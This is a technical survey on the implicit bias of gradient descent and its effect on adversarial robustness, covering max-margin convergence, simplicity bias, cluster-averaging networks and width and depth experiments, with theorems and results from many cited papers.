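In the two-point task from the first section, with (1, 0.1) positive and (−1, −0.1) negative, every gradient descent step points along (1, 0.1). Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the tilted rule, the sign of x1 + 0.1x2, on its first step. This rule has the largest possible margin, 1.005.

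On most data, the margin converges more slowly than the loss. After t steps, the loss is of order 1/t, but the margin can still fall short of its maximum by an amount of order 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of 1,000 but only halves the shortfall. A linear baseline trained only until its loss is small may therefore be much less robust than the best hyperplane.

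The theorem covers rules without a bias b. If b is an extra weight on a constant input of 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which can give a different hyperplane. The result also depends on the algorithm. Adam, a widely used method, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, for linear models, Adam keeps the largest single weight as small as possible. On the two-point task, Adam moves both weights equally when it starts from zero, and it learns the sign of x1 + x2, with an l2 margin of only 0.78.

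### Stacked linear layers

Extra linear layers add no new boundaries, but they could change which hyperplane training finds, because gradient descent adjusts each layer separately. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that with the logistic loss, the product of the layers converges to the same maximum-margin direction at any depth.

Their proof starts from gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For each pair of adjacent layers, the difference

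Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ

stays constant throughout training. The layers grow without limit, so this constant eventually becomes negligible and the two terms nearly match. The last layer has a single output, so it responds to only one direction in its input. The near match passes this property back to the layer before it, and so on to the first. In the end each layer responds to one direction, and its output points in the direction to which the next layer responds. The whole network then amounts to one weight vector multiplied by a large number.

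The theorem holds if the examples nearest the hyperplane span the input space and the initial loss is no higher than the loss with all weights at zero. For ordinary gradient descent, the step size must also shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, adding layers without a nonlinearity does not increase the l2 margin.

### Why units align early in training

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, found a case in which a nonlinear network does no better than a linear model, though it could. Their network has one hidden layer of m leaky ReLU units and no biases. A leaky ReLU outputs φ(z) = max(z, αz), with α between 0 and 1, so negative inputs shrink instead of becoming zero. The training set is linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every x with label y it also contains −x with label −y.

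Lyu and colleagues prove that, in a network with m ≥ 2 hidden units, gradient flow from small enough random weights converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1). This bound is 50 percent for two units and 99.8 percent for ten. The proof does not cover initial weights from which every unit grows with an output weight of the same sign.

Write the network as the sum of aₖφ(wₖ·x) over its units. At the start all outputs are close to zero, so every example has the same influence on the gradient and the units hardly affect one another. Let μ be the average of yx over the training set. Because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z, the kinks in φ cancel between x and −x, and each unit follows

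rate of change of wₖ = c aₖμ, and rate of change of aₖ = c wₖ·μ,

where c is a positive constant. The part of wₖ perpendicular to μ stays as it was. The part along μ and the output weight aₖ reinforce each other and grow exponentially. If the starting weights are small enough, every unit points along μ or −μ long before the outputs are large enough to change the loss much.

Units with a positive output weight point along μ, and units with a negative output weight point along −μ. The network then acts like a two-unit network, whatever its width. Its output is positive exactly when μ·x is positive. Later in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient, as in logistic regression, and both groups of units turn towards the maximum-margin direction.

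The hundred-cluster task shows how much robustness a network can lose this way. Suppose the training set also contains the mirror image of every cluster centre with the opposite label. The best hyperplane is still 10 from the centres, and a nonlinear boundary could be 70.7 away. A leaky ReLU network of any width trained from small initial weights learns that hyperplane under the theorem's technical conditions.

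Lyu and colleagues nevertheless describe this outcome as giving the network its largest possible margin. They define margin as the smallest correct output divided by the squared length of the full weight vector. A network can have the largest margin in this sense and still have a boundary much closer to the data than necessary.

### Three added points

Without symmetry, the network can do worse than a good linear classifier. Lyu and colleagues add three positive examples to any separable dataset. One is at Hw*, far from the boundary, where w* is the unit vector in the original dataset's maximum-margin direction. The other two are at εw* + Kv and εw* − Kv, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, K is large and ε is small. With probability at least 1 − 2^−m, gradient flow from small initial weights gives a boundary perpendicular to w*. This happens because the distant point dominates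 the average that sets the units' early direction, so the units line up with w*. The resulting boundary passes within ε of the two side points.

For example, suppose the original data are a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative point at (−1, 0). Add positive points at (H, 0), (0.01, 10) and (0.01, −10), and assume these values are extreme enough for the theorem. The trained network's boundary is the line x1 = 0, with a margin of 0.01. A leaky ReLU network could also represent the sign of x1 + 0.1|x2|, whose bent boundary is at least 0.995 away from all five points. Even the straight line x1 = −0.495 has a margin of 0.505, but it needs a bias, which these networks lack.

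### One linear feature among many complex ones

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find the simplest boundary that fits the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests it on data where each feature alone determines the label. The linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate across five bands with gaps of 0.2, so a classifier needs four thresholds to separate them.

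The main dataset has 50,000 training examples in 50 dimensions, with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. A random rotation mixes the coordinates. The best hyperplane has a margin of 0.1, because only the linear feature can separate the classes with a linear boundary. Examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every feature, so they are at least 0.2√50 = 1.41 apart. A nonlinear boundary that uses all the features can therefore have a margin of 0.71, about seven times as large.

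Shah and colleagues used a randomization test to find which features a trained network relies on. They replaced the values of some features with values from randomly drawn examples, which removes those features' connection with the label but keeps their range of values realistic. They scored how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

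| Data | Networks | Score with simplest feature randomized | Score with all other features randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 5-slab features | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent, depth 1 or 2 | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab feature, 49 7-slab features | The same types | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A digit above a photograph | Four deep image networks | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on data with a linear feature used only that feature, so their margin could be no larger than the hyperplane's 0.1. They had enough capacity and data to do better, since networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs perfectly. In a larger version of the task, a network with 2,000 hidden units used none of the 249 slab features. Changing the activation function, the size of the starting weights or the amount of regularisation made no difference.

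Simplicity bias can also reduce standard accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a noisy linear feature that could predict at most 95 percent of labels and 7-slab features that predicted all of them. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and the best networks reached only 94 to 95 percent accuracy on new data.

Their theorem covers a simpler case. The linear feature is +1 or −1, a 3-slab feature is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 for positive ones, and the other d − 2 coordinates are noise. After a short run of gradient descent on the hidden layer alone, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab by a factor of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the bias toward the linear feature reduces robustness only slightly, because opposite classes are √5 apart and the best nonlinear margin is therefore about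 1.12, compared with 1 for the linear rule.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to any number of complex features that are independent of one another within each class. They prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer uses only the linear feature, if gradient flow converges. Their theorem requires a margin of at least 1 on the linear feature, so the classes are at least 2 apart on that feature, while they are at most 1 apart on each complex feature. The theorem therefore covers only cases where the linear feature has a wider gap than any single complex one.

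### Digits above photographs

In a test on images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. The digits are the simpler feature. MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 all classified these images almost perfectly from the digits alone. The photographs were also informative, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone.

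Shah and colleagues then attacked three of the networks with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Accuracy under attack was at most 0.1 percent after ordinary training and between 98.1 and 99.1 percent after adversarial training, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. Adversarial training thus made the networks far more robust, but Shah and colleagues report that they still used only the digits. (A column in their results labelled as randomizing the photographs shows about 50 percent accuracy, which would mean the opposite. It probably refers to randomizing the digits, since the text and the other tests agree that the networks ignored the photographs.)

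One experiment used a synthetic dataset to test whether adversarially trained networks would use complex features when the simple ones weren't robust enough. The dataset had ten simple 5-slab features with narrow gaps and ten complex 7-slab features with wide gaps. The maximum margin was about 0.62 with all the features and 0.30 with the 5-slab features alone. Networks with 1,000 units per layer became fully robust to l2 attacks of up to 0.25 without using the 7-slab features. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed those features, training failed and accuracy fell to 50 percent. No linear rule separates these classes, so this result concerns simplicity bias more generally.

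Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, helped only when the networks differed. With several equally simple features, separately trained networks relied on different ones, and combining ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 points. When the data had one noisy linear feature among clean 7-slab features, every network relied on the linear one and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75 percent with three, five or ten networks. Morwani and colleagues instead trained each new network after removing the input directions that earlier networks had used. On real images, this made the ensemble significantly more robust to Gaussian noise.

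### Adam on three clusters

Vasudeva and colleagues argue that the linear boundary is partly a result of gradient descent, and that Adam is less likely to produce one. Their data have one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one above the other. In one version the centres are (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The clusters are Gaussian and overlap slightly, so no classifier can separate the classes perfectly.

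With gradient descent, every unit in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network ends up pointing left or right because the gradient is stronger along x1, and the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0. A simplified form of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. The units that favour the positive class then point diagonally, half up and half down, and the boundary is 3x1 + |x2| = 0, which bends around the negative cluster.

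The distance formula shows how much the bend adds:

| Boundary | Distance to nearest cluster centre |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, x1 = 0 | 0.225 |
| Best hyperplane, x1 = −0.075 | 0.300 |
| Simplified Adam, 3x1 + abs(x2) = 0 | 0.308 |
| Largest possible | 0.335 |

The boundary learned with Adam is 37 percent farther from the nearest centre than the one learned with gradient descent, but only 3 percent farther than the best hyperplane. Most of the first difference arises because the networks have no biases, so gradient descent can't shift its line to the left. A linear classifier with a bias would be nearly as robust as the network trained with Adam.

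Adam's accuracy gains were also small. With 5,000 training examples and wider clusters, the full Adam algorithm was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on new data. When the clusters were closer together, the gap was about 0.6 points.

To simplify the problem, the proofs assume unlimited data, training of only the hidden layer, and a linear loss in place of the logistic one. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse Adam with its usual averaging of past gradients only for an infinitely wide network and clusters shrunk to single points, which makes the data exactly separable. In that case gradient descent also learns a somewhat bent boundary, and it differs less from Adam than it does on the overlapping clusters.

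### Features that mislead at test time

The gap was larger when a simple feature predicted the label in training but not in the test. In one experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, training images of the digit 0 had a red patch and those of 1 and 2 had a green one. The test images had the colours swapped. A network with one hidden layer was 86 percent accurate when trained with Adam and 66.6 percent with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5 percent of test images and the Adam network on 84 percent, so the more accurate network had learned a less linear rule.

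They also used the combined digit and photograph images, but in training the digits matched the label only 95 percent of the time. Test accuracy on the combination of digit and photograph that each network handled worst was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71 and 84.7 percent, so both networks had learned a good deal about the photographs but made little use of it. Adam also did better than SGD on four standard benchmarks with misleading features, two of images and two of text.

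These results don't fully agree with those of Shah and colleagues, who found the same extreme bias on their slab data with SGD, Adam and the related RMSProp. One possible reason is that the linear feature in their data was always right. Here the digit is wrong 5 percent of the time, which leaves training errors that a network can correct only by using the photograph.

The better optimiser seems to depend on the data. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, marked each digit image with a single bright pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than either Adam or Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of its updates across directions. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better than SGD. They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest feature first, which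 helps only if that feature remains reliable. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that training on small batches makes Muon learn strong features first as well, so batch size also matters.

### Beyond one hidden layer

For linear networks, theory describes the effect of depth on the order of learning. With squared loss and suitably prepared data, a feature's strength θ in an L-layer linear network grows at the rate

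L θ^(2 − 2/L) (λ − θ),

where λ is its final strength. At θ = 0.01, growth is five times as slow with four layers as with two, and weak features fall further behind strong ones. Depth therefore makes a linear network more inclined to learn one feature at a time, although Ji and Telgarsky's result for the logistic loss shows that it ends at the same hyperplane.

Much less is known about deep nonlinear networks. Lyu and colleagues restate an earlier theorem for networks of any depth in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Under this theorem, once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to weight size. Both linear and nonlinear boundaries can meet these conditions, including some with poor margins, so the theorem doesn't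 determine which boundary training produces.

More detailed results are still limited to networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) shows that units starting with small weights cluster around a few directions even when no hyperplane separates the classes. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that a network with only two ReLU units can learn a linear function from finitely many examples when both layers train together, though training fails from some random starts. Morwani and colleagues limited their proof to one hidden layer because the training of deeper networks is not understood well enough.

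The four image networks that Shah and colleagues tested are the main evidence here about deep nonlinear networks. The randomization test shows that the networks used only the digits, but not whether their boundary between a 0 and a 1 was flat. Shah and colleagues also didn't train a linear classifier on the same images, so it is unclear whether the networks were more or less robust than one.

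## Trained networks that miss a more robust boundary

In the hundred-cluster task, a small ReLU network can represent a boundary about seven times as far from the data as the best hyperplane. Frei and colleagues proved that ordinary training doesn't find such a boundary when there are many clusters. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases. Unlike the earlier result on leaky ReLU networks, it doesn't require mirror-image data.

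### A margin problem in the weights

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and biases, and N(x) its output. The proof starts from the theorem in the previous section about margins relative to weight size. Under gradient flow with the logistic loss, once the average loss on n training examples falls below 1/n, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point (one that meets the first-order conditions) of this problem:

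minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

For a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem gives the maximum-margin hyperplane, because the nearest examples then lie at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. But small weights in a network don't imply that its boundary is far from the examples.

In the hundred-cluster task, keeping the weights small favours a less robust network. A network with two hidden units, one pointing along the sum of the positive centres and one along the sum of the negative centres, meets all the constraints with ½‖θ‖² of about 0.14. The robust network with one unit per cluster needs about 100, roughly 700 times as much, mostly because of its biases. This comparison doesn't prove that training yields a fragile network, because training may stop at a stationary point other than the minimum. Frei and colleagues therefore had to show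 that every stationary point is fragile.

### One change that flips almost every input

At a stationary point, the weights of hidden unit j satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ × [the sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training examples that switch the unit on],

where vⱼ is the unit's output weight. The numbers λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for any example with yᵢN(xᵢ) above 1. Each unit's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs.

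Frei and colleagues then add up the coefficients of each cluster's examples over all units with a positive output weight, and show that the totals have the same order of magnitude for every positive cluster. If one positive cluster had a much smaller total, the network couldn't output 1 on that cluster's examples. So the units with a positive output weight respond to all the positive clusters, and those with a negative output weight respond to all the negative ones.

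The network is therefore open to the same attack as the linear rule, a small step along every cluster direction at once. Let

z = η × [the sum of yⱼμⱼ over all k clusters],

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, yⱼ is its label, and η is a small positive number. Subtracting z from a positive input, or adding it to a negative one, moves the output towards the wrong sign. A step of length s changes the output by at least order s√(c²k/d), where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. The output on a typical input is of order 1, so a change of length

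order √(d/(c²k))

is enough to flip it. With high probability over the training set, this works on nearly all new inputs, although the network labels nearly all of them correctly without an attack.

The same perturbation z, up to sign, works for every input and every network to which training might converge. This holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as the loss falls below 1/n. Widening the hidden layer therefore can't make the trained network robust here, even though a network of width k can represent the robust solution.

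With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem requires about 8,500 training examples. It also requires each cluster to be almost a single point, with a standard deviation per coordinate below about 0.0024 if the centres are exactly perpendicular. To allow a standard deviation of 1, the proof would need more than 8 billion dimensions. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but the result may hold under much looser ones.

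### The same order as the best hyperplane

The best linear margin on perpendicular clusters is √(d/k), or 10 in the example. With equal numbers of positive and negative clusters, the size of the attack on the trained network is of the same order. The attack also points in the same direction as one on the best linear classifier, whose weight vector is the sum of yⱼμⱼ. The nonlinear units therefore improve robustness by at most a constant factor, however many clusters there are.

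The theorem doesn't give the constant, so on a particular task the network could be somewhat more robust than the best hyperplane. It could also be less robust, because the theorem sets only an upper bound on its robustness.

### Nearly perpendicular training points

An earlier theorem, from *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), used the same margin problem for individual training points instead of clusters. It considers m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the classes are of comparable size, a single change of order √(d/m) flips the trained network's classification of every training input.

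Suppose the inputs are exactly perpendicular and d is 10,000. The theorem then allows up to 3,333 inputs, and with that many, the attack's length is about 1.7, ignoring a constant factor. But there is a network of the same kind whose classification of any training input flips only if the input changes by nearly 25.

This theorem doesn't cover new inputs, and it requires fewer training examples than the input dimension d. For inputs drawn at random from a sphere, it allows only about √d / log d examples. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, though, the same small change flipped almost all the training examples even when there were far more examples than dimensions. Changing the network's width didn't affect the size of this change. The theorem of Frei and colleagues removes both restrictions by requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular, and it reduces to the earlier theorem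 when each cluster shrinks to a point.

### Hidden units that average the clusters

These theorems show that the trained network is fragile, but not what its boundary looks like. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, answered that question by following gradient descent step by step on perpendicular clusters. They proved that the weight vector of every hidden unit with a positive output weight approaches the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres. Units with a negative output weight do the same for the negative centres, and the biases stay negligible. Apart from a scaling factor, the network computes

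max(0, A) − max(0, B),

where A is the sum of μⱼ·x over the positive clusters and B is the sum over the negative ones.

This function has the same sign as A − B, except that it outputs zero when neither A nor B is positive. The sign of A − B is the best linear rule in the hundred-cluster task. The averaging network's boundary is also exactly 10 from each centre, so the constant factor here is 1 and the network is no more robust than the hyperplane.

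The proof assumes fixed output weights, very small starting weights, and a dimension of at least order k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, that is order 10^20. Li, Pan and colleagues note that these conditions may be stricter than necessary, and their experiments support this. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, each unit aligned about equally with all five clusters of its class.

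They found the same pattern in a small two-layer ReLU network trained on top of a deep network. They replaced the last layer of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network already trained on CIFAR-10, with the small network. They then merged the ten classes into two groups of five and trained only the new layers. They used the average internal representation of each original class as its cluster centre, and the units again aligned about equally with the five classes in their group.

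### Labels for each cluster

Training can find the robust boundary if the labels identify the clusters. Li, Pan and colleagues kept ReLU units but trained the network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from, with one output per cluster. A softmax function turned the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to 1. To get a two-class answer, they added up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones.

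Gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class rule withstands attacks of order √d instead of √(d/k). The exponentials in the softmax make the largest output dominate, so an attacker can no longer add up many small changes along different cluster directions. The biases in the hand-built robust network have the same effect.

The finer labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a network whose output for each cluster responds to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It classifies the clusters almost perfectly and has a tiny training loss, but an input change of order √(d/k) still flips its two-class prediction. The robust result therefore depends on both the labels and which accurate network gradient descent finds.

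Finer labels may help deep networks too. In an experiment with ResNet18 networks trained from scratch, the two-class task was to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other five on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten labels had higher accuracy under l2 attacks than networks trained on two labels, even though both gave two-class answers in the test. These results don't show how a deep network compares with a linear model, because the experiment didn't include one and a linear model is far from perfect on CIFAR-10.

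### Units that raise their input to a power

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and changed the hidden units instead. Their polynomial ReLU unit contributes

v × max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p − 1)

to the output. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. The unit therefore responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

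This changes what units learn early in training, when the weights are still tiny. Consider a unit with a positive output weight, and let cⱼ be the cosine between its weight vector and positive centre j. The pull towards that centre is proportional to cⱼ^(p − 1). Suppose that two of the cosines are 0.2 and 0.1:

- With p = 1, both pulls are equal, so the smaller cosine catches up and the unit turns towards the average of the centres.
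- With p = 2, the first pull is twice as strong, which keeps the ratio of the two cosines at 2 to 1.
- With p = 3, the first pull is four times as strong, so the larger cosine gets further ahead and the unit turns towards a single centre.

The power also changes how well the finished network resists attacks. Suppose each unit points at one cluster centre and has no bias. With p = 1, an attacker can still add up small changes along all the centres of the opposite class. With p = 2 or more, the powers shrink these small responses so much that spreading the change gains nothing, and the shortest attack goes straight towards one centre of the other class. In the hundred-cluster task, the distances are:

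| Classifier | Distance from a centre to the boundary |
|---|---|
| Best hyperplane | 10 |
| ReLU network that averages the clusters | 10 |
| One ReLU unit per cluster, without biases | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, p = 2 or more | 70.7 |
| Largest possible | 70.7 |

The network must therefore both separate the clusters internally and suppress weak responses. A bias, a power or a softmax can do the latter.

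Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that gradient flow from small random weights leads to the averaging network when p = 1 and to one unit per cluster when p is at least 3, provided p isn't too large. With a very large p, a unit responds only to inputs almost exactly in line with its weights, so its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. At that point they had a proof only for the early stage of training on the exact cluster centres. In their experiments, networks of 2,000 units trained on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions matched the conjecture for both p = 1 and p = 3.

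Li, Pan and colleagues then proved a version for p = 1. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the other half. A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, describes data made of normally distributed clusters. When the cluster centres have length 1, no classifier can reliably withstand attacks of length √2/2, or about 0.707. If p is above 2 and the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow converges to a network that withstands attacks of almost that length, even with no attacked inputs in the training data. The proof assumes squared loss, equally many examples from each cluster, and small starting weights, with each unit's input and output weights equal in length.

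In their 2024 experiments on real images, Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones, after subtracting the average image and scaling every image to the same length. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks rose with p, and the networks with p above 1 were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, the units didn't learn individual digits, so the cluster theory doesn't fully explain the result. Min and Vidal suggest that the networks with higher p were more robust because their hidden layers kept more of the differences between images.

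### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. They argue that networks base their decisions on a small part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker has to change only that part.

Gao and colleagues' main theorem uses 2^d inputs of the form x = Az, where z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and A is a d-by-d table of independent standard normal numbers. The label is the last entry of z. With high probability, inputs from different classes are at least a constant times √d apart. The classifier is a network of linear layers that, on every input, outputs exactly +1 for the correct class and −1 for the other. They prove that a change to the input whose length does not grow with d is enough to flip the network's answer.

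The proof works because only one weight vector produces the required outputs. It points along the part of A's last column that is perpendicular to all the other columns. The length of that part is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, typically about 0.7, and every input lies at that distance from the boundary. The classifier does not use the other d − 1 directions, although they contribute most of the distance between the classes.

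A stack of linear layers computes a single linear function, so this theorem is about linear classifiers. It gives another example of a task where a nonlinear boundary could be far more robust than a particular hyperplane. The condition on the outputs is also restrictive, because a linear classifier only has to get the signs right, and one with unequal outputs may have a larger margin.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one of ten linear networks trained with d = 12 was about ten times as robust as the theory predicted. The length of its shortest attack was 0.78 of the distance between the classes, while the prediction was 0.07. The network classified every training example correctly, but was apparently more robust because it had learned a different direction from the one in the theorem. For the other nine networks, the measured and predicted values agreed to within about 0.04.

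For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues prove only a local result. Near a given input, a small change affects the outputs only through its components along the outputs' gradients, so an attacker can ignore every other direction. This holds for any smooth classifier, including a robust one. How much an attacker gains depends on the angle between the gradients and the direction to the other class. An earlier version of the paper, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), estimates a gain of order √d by treating the gradients as random, but a trained network's gradients aren't random. It also states a theorem for a two-layer nonlinear network, but the proof multiplies the layers together as if the network were linear. The evidence that trained nonlinear networks compress features in this way therefore comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments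 on MNIST and ImageNet.

### Slow progress towards the best margin

Even when training leads to the most robust boundary, it may take a very long time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and a single input number,

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

trained on the points −1 and +1 with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. They proved that once both points are correctly classified with a low enough loss, gradient descent with a small fixed step size approaches this margin from almost every start, but after t steps the shortfall is still of order 1/ln t.

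After enough training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never exactly zero. The denominator grows only like ln t because the gradients shrink exponentially as the outputs grow.

In about 10 percent of successful runs from a standard random start, the numerator settles at 1 or more. Coming within 0.01 of the best margin then requires a denominator of at least 100, which would take more than 10^40 steps. But the network reaches a useful margin much sooner. With a numerator of 1 and the step size of 0.05 that Smorodinsky and colleagues used in their simulations, the shortfall after a million steps is roughly 0.09, so the network has reached about 90 percent of the best margin.

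Linear models trained by gradient descent improve at the same logarithmic rate, so this result doesn't favour either kind of model. Linear models can improve faster with other methods, such as scaling each step by the current loss, which reduces the shortfall to order 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such methods may not work for ReLU networks, where too large a step can permanently switch off a unit.

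### Whether the theorems extend to deeper networks

The link between gradient flow and the margin problem holds at any depth for ReLU networks without biases beyond the first layer. The next step, that every stationary point is fragile, has been proved only for one hidden layer. In such a network, the sign of a unit's output weight determines whether the unit raises or lowers the output on all inputs. In a deeper network, the same first-layer unit can raise the output for one input and lower it for another, depending on which later units are on. Its weights are still a sum of training inputs, but the signs in that sum no longer have to match the labels, so the argument that one change lowers the correct output on every input no longer holds.

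The most direct test of depth is an experiment that Min and Vidal reported in 2025, on data with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The best hyperplane is 0.23 from the cluster centres, while the largest possible distance for any boundary is 0.707. Logistic regression, a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units, a network of depth 4 and a tanh network all failed to find a robust boundary. A two-layer network with p = 3 came close to the largest possible robustness. On this data, changing the activation function to p = 3 helped, but adding layers didn't. This is a single synthetic dataset, though, and very deep networks or other architectures might behave differently.

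*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the cluster theory to the internal representations of trained deep networks. It uses the approximate clusters in these representations to build classifiers with provable robustness guarantees. In general, a guarantee about changes to a representation protects the original input only if the earlier layers don't greatly magnify small changes.

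The theory is also incomplete for networks with one hidden layer, since all of these results about nonlinear networks depend on clustered data or nearly perpendicular points. Frei and colleagues leave open whether every stationary point classifies new inputs as accurately as the maximum-margin hyperplane when the data are linearly separable but not clustered.

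## Measured effects of width, depth and adversarial training

Most theorems about trained nonlinear networks cover only a single hidden layer, but experiments can vary the width and depth of larger networks. Most of these experiments use tasks that are far from linearly separable, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Larger networks are usually both more accurate and more robust on these tasks, and the two effects are hard to separate.

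### Average stability after ordinary training

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, treated width and depth separately. They measured how far a small random change to the input moves a network's output, using the average size of

∇f(x)·(x̂ − x),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x and x̂ is a random point within distance ε of x. A lower value means that the network is more stable on average.

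Their main theorem covers ReLU networks whose weights barely move during training, which theorists call lazy training. It gives an upper bound for a network with L layers, m units per layer, d inputs and o outputs. Under He initialization, a common scheme that draws each starting weight with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the average output change divided by ε is at most of order

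√(L³m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

As the width m increases, the first term rises until m reaches L³/2 and then shrinks towards zero. Taken literally, this puts the peak at 32 units per layer for a four-layer network and 500 for a ten-layer one. Extra width therefore makes a narrow network less robust and a wide one more robust, until it eventually makes no difference. Fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384, showed the same rise and fall. For two-layer networks whose weights start very small and change a lot during training, Zhu and colleagues found that extra width helped whether the network was narrow or wide, although their proof covers only the early part of training.

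The effect of depth depended on how the weights were initialized. With He initialization, the bound grows polynomially with the number of layers. LeCun initialization uses half the variance, which multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(L−2), a factor that falls by about 29 percent with each added layer. In MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers, adding layers made the output less stable with He initialization and more stable with LeCun.

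The LeCun result doesn't show that depth moves the decision boundary away from the data. LeCun initialization is He initialization with every weight divided by √2. In a ReLU network without biases, this shrinks the output but doesn't move the boundary. Training could later give the LeCun- and He-initialized networks different boundaries, but this measure can't distinguish a more distant boundary from smaller outputs. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks are hard to train from LeCun initialization because the signal weakens at every layer.

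### Width and worst-case stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied adversarially trained networks. Their loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty on the harm an attack can do. They call an input stable if no change within the attack limit alters the network's prediction, right or wrong. Accuracy under attack counts only stable inputs with correct predictions.

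The experiment used 34-layer networks of three widths, trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in many small steps to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within the limit. The widths below are multiples of the narrowest network's width.

| Width | λ | Standard accuracy | Stable inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
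| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

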